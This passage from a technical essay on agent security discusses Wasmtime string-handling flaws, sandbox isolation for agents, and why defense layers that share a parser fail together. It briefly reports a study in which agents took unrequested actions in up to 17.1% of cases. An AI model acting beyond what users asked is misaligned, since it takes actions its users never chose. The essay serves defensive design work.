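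- Wasmtime checked the length of some text in the wrong unit, according to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* (2026), an entry in the Julia programming language's security database. The text used UTF-16, an encoding made of two-byte units. Wasmtime counted the units when it should have counted bytes, so it could read past the end of the memory it had checked.
- Before copying text into a component, Wasmtime asked the component where to put it. It then wrote to that location without checking the answer, as JuliaLang's *Wasmtime has out-of-bounds write or crash when transcoding component model strings* (2026) explains.
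- Text that began at an unsuitable position in memory could crash the host.

The error in units is itself a representation confusion, in the code meant to prevent it. For a text of 1,000 two-byte units, the check approved 1,000 bytes, but the copying code read 2,000.

Wasmtime is written in Rust, and its developers had automatically tested large numbers of valid strings. They had only a few handwritten tests for invalid strings, which a hostile component would be most likely to send. The Bytecode Alliance says that fuzzing with invalid strings could conceivably have found all three flaws.

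The two most serious flaws were in Wasmtime's compilers and could let a program escape the sandbox. Researchers had formally verified part of one compiler, but nobody had updated their mathematical model after a change in version 32. When the developers updated the model, the verification found the same error that the AI search had found.

These flaws are a reason to test the Component Model more thoroughly, but not to abandon it. Its text-handling code is in one place, so one repair protects every application that installs the update. If each application had its own code for passing text, its developers would have to find and fix their own mistakes.

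### Free text, general tools and shared flaws

Agents are useful largely because they can handle free text and general tools. Strict types work well for fetching a page, but a shell accepts commands in a complete programming language, and nobody can list in advance every command a coding agent might need. Strict types also made the bug-fixing agent described earlier much less useful.

Restrictions do not always have such large drawbacks. Rashidi reports that IsolateGPT, which limits how an agent's third-party components can interact, slowed most tested queries by less than 30%. *CBCL* (2026) presents a more flexible format, a language for messages between agents that follows LangSec's principles but lets agents extend the language while they are running.

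Where strict types are impractical, von Hippel and Miyazono suggest isolating the tool instead. For example, an agent could run any command on a temporary copy of a database. YoloFS, another project in Rashidi's survey, is a proposed file system that holds an agent's changes separately and can undo them. Its developers reviewed 290 reports of misuse and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions.

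This approach suits coding agents better than trying to interpret every shell command, but somebody still has to decide which changes to keep.

Types also don't show whether the user wanted an action. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless actions that nobody had asked for in up to 17.1% of cases, and each of those actions could have been a valid request.

Adding more layers of protection helps less if they share a flaw. Suppose each of two layers fails against one attack in 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail against

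1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

attacks. But if half of each layer's failures come from a library that both of them use, a single flaw in it defeats both, and they fail together against at least one attack in 200. That is 50 times as many.

Parsing once can create this problem, because every later step depends on the same parser. It is still better than using two parsers that disagree, since developers can concentrate their testing and proofs on one. But the next layer should not depend on that parser too. In the bicycle example, the harness could run the summarising model's tools, if it had any, in a virtual machine that contains no passwords. Even if the proxy misread a host name and let the tools contact the wrong server, they would have no passwords to send.
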